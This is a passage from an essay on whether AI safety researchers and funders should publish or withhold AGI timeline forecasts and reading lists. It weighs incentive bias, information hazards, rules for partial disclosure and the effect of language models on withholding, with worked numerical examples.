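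A gap between private and public views can also have ordinary causes. Tom Davidson's model of how AI speeds up research, which gave earlier dates than the biological anchors report, came out about two months after ChatGPT. An engineer on the project recalled that the basic model and argument were in place by December 2021 and that Davidson spent the next year adding features and responding to feedback. This account counts against any suspicion that Open Philanthropy held the model back until earlier dates became respectable. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post doubted that a large, dysfunctional organisation could have noticed the change in opinion, reversed its policy and finished the report within two months.

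The explanation is convincing, but outsiders still waited more than a year for the argument, and a long review can leave them as badly informed as deliberate secrecy would.

The same commenter described another reason for keeping a timeline private. While working at a research centre that Open Philanthropy funded, the commenter asked someone from Open Philanthropy for their view on a question. That person refused to answer, so that grantees would not fit their beliefs to the funder's. The commenter found this frustrating, but withholding views does help to prevent double counting. A funder could get most of that benefit by asking others for their estimates first and publishing its own afterwards.

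### Incentives to give an early date

Taylor objected to secrecy, but her essay's main claim was that several pressures push people toward dates that are too early. Companies gain investment and attention if people believe AGI is near, and she thought this had affected even people who weren't trying to sell anything. To show how widely the belief had spread, she cited a survey in which, according to one reader, 73% of technology executives expected the singularity within ten years.

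By "scam" she did not necessarily mean deliberate deception. The discussion below the essay included a comparison to Bernie Madoff's pyramid scheme, because such a scheme works the same way whether or not the person running it knows the claims are false. Critics replied that calling something a scam still accuses people of dishonesty, while the essay could show only that their reasoning might be biased.

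They also objected that one could write an equally persuasive essay about bias in the other direction. In 2019, several of the best-known AI researchers said AGI was far away. Many worried that their field would lose credibility and funding if excitement ended in disappointment, as had happened before. On the other hand, think tanks and universities benefit from describing a technology as both powerful and dangerous, because governments then need their advice. A list of incentives shows where to look for bias, but it doesn't show whether the final estimate is too early or too late.

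One participant in the 2019 discussion admitted six years later to having been "way too bearish" about AI's practical and economic impact. The participant still disliked some of the boosters' arguments and thought "AGI" may have been the wrong word for what they were describing. But the participant conceded that the boosters, whatever their incentives, had been right at the crudest level that most people underrated AI.

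This shows the danger of dismissing a forecast because the forecaster gains from it, though it doesn't vindicate every early date forecast in 2019, many of which have now passed. Others need to see the argument to find out whether a forecaster with something to gain is right, and secrecy prevents that.

Secrecy also makes people misread what organisations do. Someone who thinks they have a 5% chance of having Lyme disease may go straight to a doctor, because early treatment is a small burden compared with the harm it can prevent. Similarly, a safety organisation can spend most of its effort on early AGI without thinking that early AGI is the most likely case.

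Suppose that safety research has diminishing returns, so that the value of one more year of work is proportional to 1 divided by the total work done before AGI arrives. Researchers will complete 100 years of work if AGI comes early and 1,000 if it comes late. If the chance of early arrival is 20%, the expected values of an extra year of work aimed at each case are in the ratio

(0.2 / 100) : (0.8 / 1,000) = 2.5 : 1

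The organisation should put its next year of work into the early case even though it thinks the late case is four times as likely. An outsider who saw only its projects would guess a much shorter timeline than the one it holds. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post similarly argues that a different official estimate might have changed few of Open Philanthropy's technical grants, because people usually want to act on shorter timelines, since they have more influence over those futures.

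### Does discussion bring AGI closer?

When Taylor published her 2021 account, a reader asked whether anyone really believed that discussing timelines on a forum could make AGI arrive sooner. Someone replied that it might already have done so. In their account, talk of short timelines had some effect on research into scaling laws, which encouraged OpenAI to build much larger models, and this sped up progress by "a decent amount". They still thought the benefits of public discussion probably outweighed the harm.

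The chain is plausible because people at leading laboratories read the same forums. But each step is one person's judgement, and nobody has measured how much of OpenAI's decision came from forum discussions and how much from its own experiments, which showed that its larger models were better.

Another participant replied that the argument might have made sense in 2017 but not in 2021. They said that anyone who had ignored the evidence for scaling after GPT-2, GPT-3 and all of OpenAI's writing about them was unlikely to change course over one more forum post. The first person answered that most AI companies still didn't take scaling seriously, so more of them could join in.

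That was a fair answer in 2021, but it is much weaker now. AI capital spending is close to $1 trillion a year, so very few companies still need to be told that larger models might work. Forecast dates for AGI are even less secret, because the heads of AI companies announce their own.

Another example involves a technical idea rather than a date. In about 2014, one participant thought of treating the frequencies in a song as a picture, so that image software could work on music. The first similar paper the participant knew of appeared in 2018. Publishing the idea might have brought such work forward by up to four years. It might also have made no difference, either because the idea was poor or because nobody acted on it. The participant pointed out that music companies had little reason to fund such work. People who keep an idea to themselves almost never find out what would have happened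 if they had published it.

Others doubt that ideas are worth much by themselves. One experienced participant in a later discussion argued that ideas that greatly improve AI are rare, and that researchers ignore most suggestions from outsiders because they are busy with their own. On this view, researchers have enough ideas but don't know which are correct. Another participant noted that many clever ideas in the history of deep learning didn't work, and that the inventors of many successful ones were wrong about why they worked.

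This argument is more reassuring about a speculative forum post than about a reading list. A list from an unknown enthusiast only adds more suggestions, but one from a respected researcher with access to unpublished results could show developers which existing ideas are correct, which is the valuable information according to this argument.

### The case for near-total secrecy

One forum writer has defended a much stricter policy, under which almost all ideas and research about AI would stay in private conversations between trusted safety researchers. The writer argues that making a safe superintelligence is harder than making any superintelligence, and that far more people, with far more money, are working on the easier problem. A published insight is therefore likely to help them more than it helps safety researchers.

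The proposed test can be written as a subtraction. If publishing something brings a solution to the safety problem forward by a months, and brings superintelligence forward by c months, the time available for safety work changes by

a − c

If an insight saves safety researchers three months and AGI developers five, safety researchers have two months less to finish their work before AGI arrives. The writer thinks the insight nearly always saves developers more time, and that people should then keep it to themselves even if both savings are tiny.

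The forum writer rejects several common excuses for posting research publicly. The writer argues that calling an idea dangerous tells people it is powerful, and that lacking a good private channel is no reason to use a public one. Even if secrecy makes safety research harder, the writer says, it might still be better than the present situation, in which people post research freely.

A critic answered that nobody can think about making AI safe without thinking about AI, and that good researchers can't do their best work in an atmosphere of "paranoid secrecy". The critic also asked where the policy would end. Work on music generation attracts money to AI without aiming at AGI, and studies of primate vision might inspire better models, so a rule broad enough to cover these too would come close to opposing computer science.

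Defenders replied that useful AI attracts investment, and that the companies receiving it don't pay for the risks they impose on everyone else. That is a serious argument for limiting some technical research, but it does little to justify withholding forecasts. A survey of expected dates contains no technical methods, so c should be very close to zero, while a can be positive if the survey helps safety researchers decide which projects they have time to finish.

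The calculation also covers only researchers. Governments, schools and workers, who are not trying to build AI, need to know how soon it might change their lives.

### What secrecy costs

Critics of secrecy say it harms the safety field in several ways. Researchers who don't discuss their timelines are more likely to be wrong and to choose less relevant projects. Others waste time reconstructing the same arguments or working out whom to trust. Groups find it harder to coordinate when they don't know what others believe. Outside researchers, including those who build AI, may conclude that the field has no good arguments.

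Safety researchers have no obvious advantage over other machine learning researchers in predicting how AI will reach human level, and most detailed predictions of future technology turn out to be wrong. If a secret argument is wrong, publishing it helps developers little and lets others correct it. The people most confident in their secret arguments may therefore have the greatest need for others to check those arguments.

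Silence can also mislead others about what experts believe. One set of notes on timeline research suggests that most researchers with short timelines expect easy improvements in algorithms, and that funders may underestimate how common this view is because safety researchers avoid discussing the details.

Suppose 100 researchers have examined the case for early AGI, and 50 find it strong. If half of those 50 keep quiet for safety reasons and everyone else publishes, readers see 25 people who find the case strong and 50 who don't, so support appears to be 33% instead of 50%. Taylor wrote that she would have written a very different essay, or none, if she had found the technical arguments for early AGI convincing. One reader noticed that others might be staying silent because they find those arguments convincing.

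This bias is the opposite of the one in the catalogues, where people who predict early dates seem more likely to publish, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

Secrecy is also unfair to honest researchers with real secrets. If a researcher can neither reveal a dangerous argument nor explain why it is dangerous, outsiders may assume it doesn't exist. One participant warned that punishing such researchers would discourage careful work or pressure them into revealing too much. Another replied that these researchers can usually explain the problem with a hypothetical example or a historical case, and that those who refuse to do even this should expect to lose some credibility.

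The second position seems more reasonable as a general rule. Outsiders can't distinguish a real secret from a weak argument, and if secrecy had no downside, anyone with a weak argument could claim to have a secret.

Safety researchers faced a similar choice earlier, when they had to decide whether to publish the idea that an AI might improve itself very quickly, which could have inspired developers to try it. They published, and one participant in the 2019 discussion considers this clearly the right decision. Publishing probably did interest some developers in the idea, but without it, far fewer people would have worked on AI safety, and METR would have had less reason to measure how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic.

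### Rules for partial disclosure

Several proposals fall between publishing everything and publishing nothing. The simplest is to publish the full probability distribution for when AGI will arrive, explain the public reasons for it, and say how much of it rests on private reasons.

Suppose that a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance by 2035. Public reasons alone would give 40%, and the forecaster gives them 70% of the weight and the private reasons 30%. If p is the probability that the private reasons alone would give,

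0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × p = 50%

so p is about 73%. Readers learn that the private reasons point to a much earlier date, without learning what they are. They can also catch some exaggeration. With these weights the forecast has to lie between 28% and 58%, because p can't be below 0% or above 100%. A forecaster who announced 75% would have made a mistake or understated the role of the secret.

The rule doesn't prevent double counting. If ten forecasters each attribute 30% of their estimate to private reasons, they might have ten separate secrets or have heard the same rumour. Unless they say what those reasons are, a reviewer can't tell which, and may count one rumour ten times.

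Even admitting that a secret exists can reveal something about it. One participant recalled that the official justification for the American Space Shuttle didn't make sense, so Soviet planners inferred a hidden purpose and built a copy. There was apparently no such purpose, but if there had been, knowing that it existed might have helped them find it. Competitors could similarly infer from a sudden change in a well-known researcher's forecast that a new method works. The risk is much smaller when little of the evidence behind the forecast is private or when the forecast changes gradually.

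A second rule is to withhold certain technical reasons for short timelines. One participant in the 2021 discussion saw no real problem with a forum post that said only that timelines were short. But the participant thought explaining the path to AGI could be a problem if it depended on an obscure line of research, or if it depended on a known but disputed one and the post added new evidence or a strong new argument. The participant would also be more careful about a famous scientist or politician announcing that a focused project could build AGI now, since this might start a race.

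Someone else objected that an explanation could do much harm only if its author knew the path to AGI in considerable detail. Few people do, and if AGI is close enough that some do, others will probably find the path soon anyway. This makes dangerous explanations rare, but an author who does know the path can't assume their explanation is safe just because most are.

The third approach is to show the evidence to an intermediary whom both sides trust. If Alice has a private reason and Bob doubts her, she can show it to Carol, who can tell Bob how seriously to take it. No single person has everybody's trust, so different doubters may need different intermediaries.

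METR's report on Anthropic works roughly like this. Anthropic redacted some evidence, and METR told readers how strong it found that evidence. This was much better than a company's unsupported claim, but other researchers still can't judge the evidence for themselves.

One proposal was that authors talk to at least one scientist before posting, and otherwise discuss non-technical information openly by default. A critic thought this too lax and preferred not to publish anything both new and powerful. Neither standard would restrict much timeline research. Even a new survey result gives nobody a new ability, and the main papers on scaling, though powerful, are no longer new.

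Consulting only one person has another weakness. If ten people independently have the same dangerous idea, and each asks one adviser who wrongly approves publication 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of them publishes is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

This assumes that the advisers' mistakes are independent. A shared adviser would make such leaks less frequent, but could also repeat the same mistake and block useful work every time.

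### What a reading list adds

Public reading lists on AGI already exist. 80,000 Hours' *11 essential readings on AI safety, risk, and alignment* (2025) includes arguments for early dates, in the scenario *AI 2027* and Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, as well as Ege Erdil's case for timelines of several decades. 80,000 Hours chose the works for their influence on the debate and says it doesn't agree with everything in them.

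A good reading list can save a lot of time. Researchers at Apollo Research published *An Opinionated Evals Reading List*, a guide to testing AI models, because other people's papers had saved them "many months of research effort". They warn that they probably missed relevant work and that the choices reflect their own opinions. Reading the papers saved them that time, and a list can pass on only part of the saving by helping others find the papers.

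Apollo Research recommends a paper on observational scaling laws that shows how to use benchmark results to predict the performance of larger models in the same family. A forecaster can use this method to estimate future capability, a safety team to plan tests, and a developer to decide whether a larger model is worth the cost. No rule could restrict the paper to forecasters, and developers probably know it already.

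All the papers are public, but the forum writer who favours near-total secrecy argues that "already out there" is a matter of degree. Even if 85% of the people who could use an idea know about it, the writer sees a reason not to make it 87%. Bostrom's concept of an attention hazard supports this in principle, since researchers have limited time and even experts overlook useful papers.

Whether to withhold a reading list depends partly on what it draws attention to. A developer who reads every survey and review of AGI timelines learns when other people expect AGI, which is little help in designing a model. The list might convince an investor that AGI is close, but company leaders and newspapers already give that message to a much larger audience.

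The effect of a reading list on when AGI arrives is easy to overestimate. If a new list has a one in 1,000 chance of bringing AGI forward by a month, the expected change is about 43 minutes. A thousand such lists would add up to a month only if each had a separate effect, but a second list that recommends the same papers to the same people adds almost nothing. The one in 1,000 figure is a guess, and it is probably far too high for a list of forecasting papers.

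In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued that the effect of publishing AI research depends partly on whether people who might misuse the knowledge would have obtained it anyway. Such people would almost certainly find well-known public papers without a reading list. Shevlane and Dafoe also warned against borrowing the customs of computer security, where publishing a flaw often helps because engineers can then fix it. Nobody can fix a dangerous method for building AGI with a software update, so openness about such methods needs a separate justification that sharing a list of surveys does not.

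A reading list that points to a technical route to AGI deserves more caution. Suppose a researcher with inside knowledge picks five neglected papers and explains that together they solve a problem that has held up every major laboratory. The claim that the papers fit together is new, even though their contents are public, and it could help a developer as much as a new paper would. The researcher should treat it like any other unpublished technical result, even if it is presented as a bibliography.

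### Lists that a language model can compile

Withholding a list is also less effective if anyone can ask a language model to make one. Nobody appears to have tested how well current models compile reading lists on AGI timelines, but related evidence suggests they can do much of the compiling. RAND's team used language models to draft its review of the field, though the researchers had to catch invented papers and other errors.

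In 2025, when Yudkowsky asked about Open Philanthropy's past beliefs, he told readers not to bother searching with language models because he had already done so. He could now search public material easily, but he still needed insiders to tell him what people had said in private.

Language models can make withholding a reading list less effective. Suppose that a field has 600 papers and a reader needs 15 minutes to judge each one. Without a list, the search takes 150 hours, or nearly four working weeks. If a language model narrows the 600 papers to 60 candidates, the search takes 15 hours, so withholding a good list delays the reader by about two working days instead of weeks. Even the longer delay would matter little to a large laboratory, which can divide the reading among its staff.

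Withholding a reading list most hurts people without colleagues in the field, such as civil servants and students. They are also less able to notice when a language model has invented a paper or repeated a discredited finding, such as Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts and non-experts. Someone who knows the literature can include a one-sentence warning about this in the list.

Compilers could still usefully withhold their own unpublished knowledge, including a judgement that some obscure technical paper is more important than it looks. If a list has always included technical methods, removing such a paper might attract attention. Compilers can avoid this by deciding at the start to cover surveys, forecasts and measurements, and to leave out papers on how to build AI. Readers then cannot infer what a compiler knows from a paper's absence, and the list remains useful for estimating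 dates.
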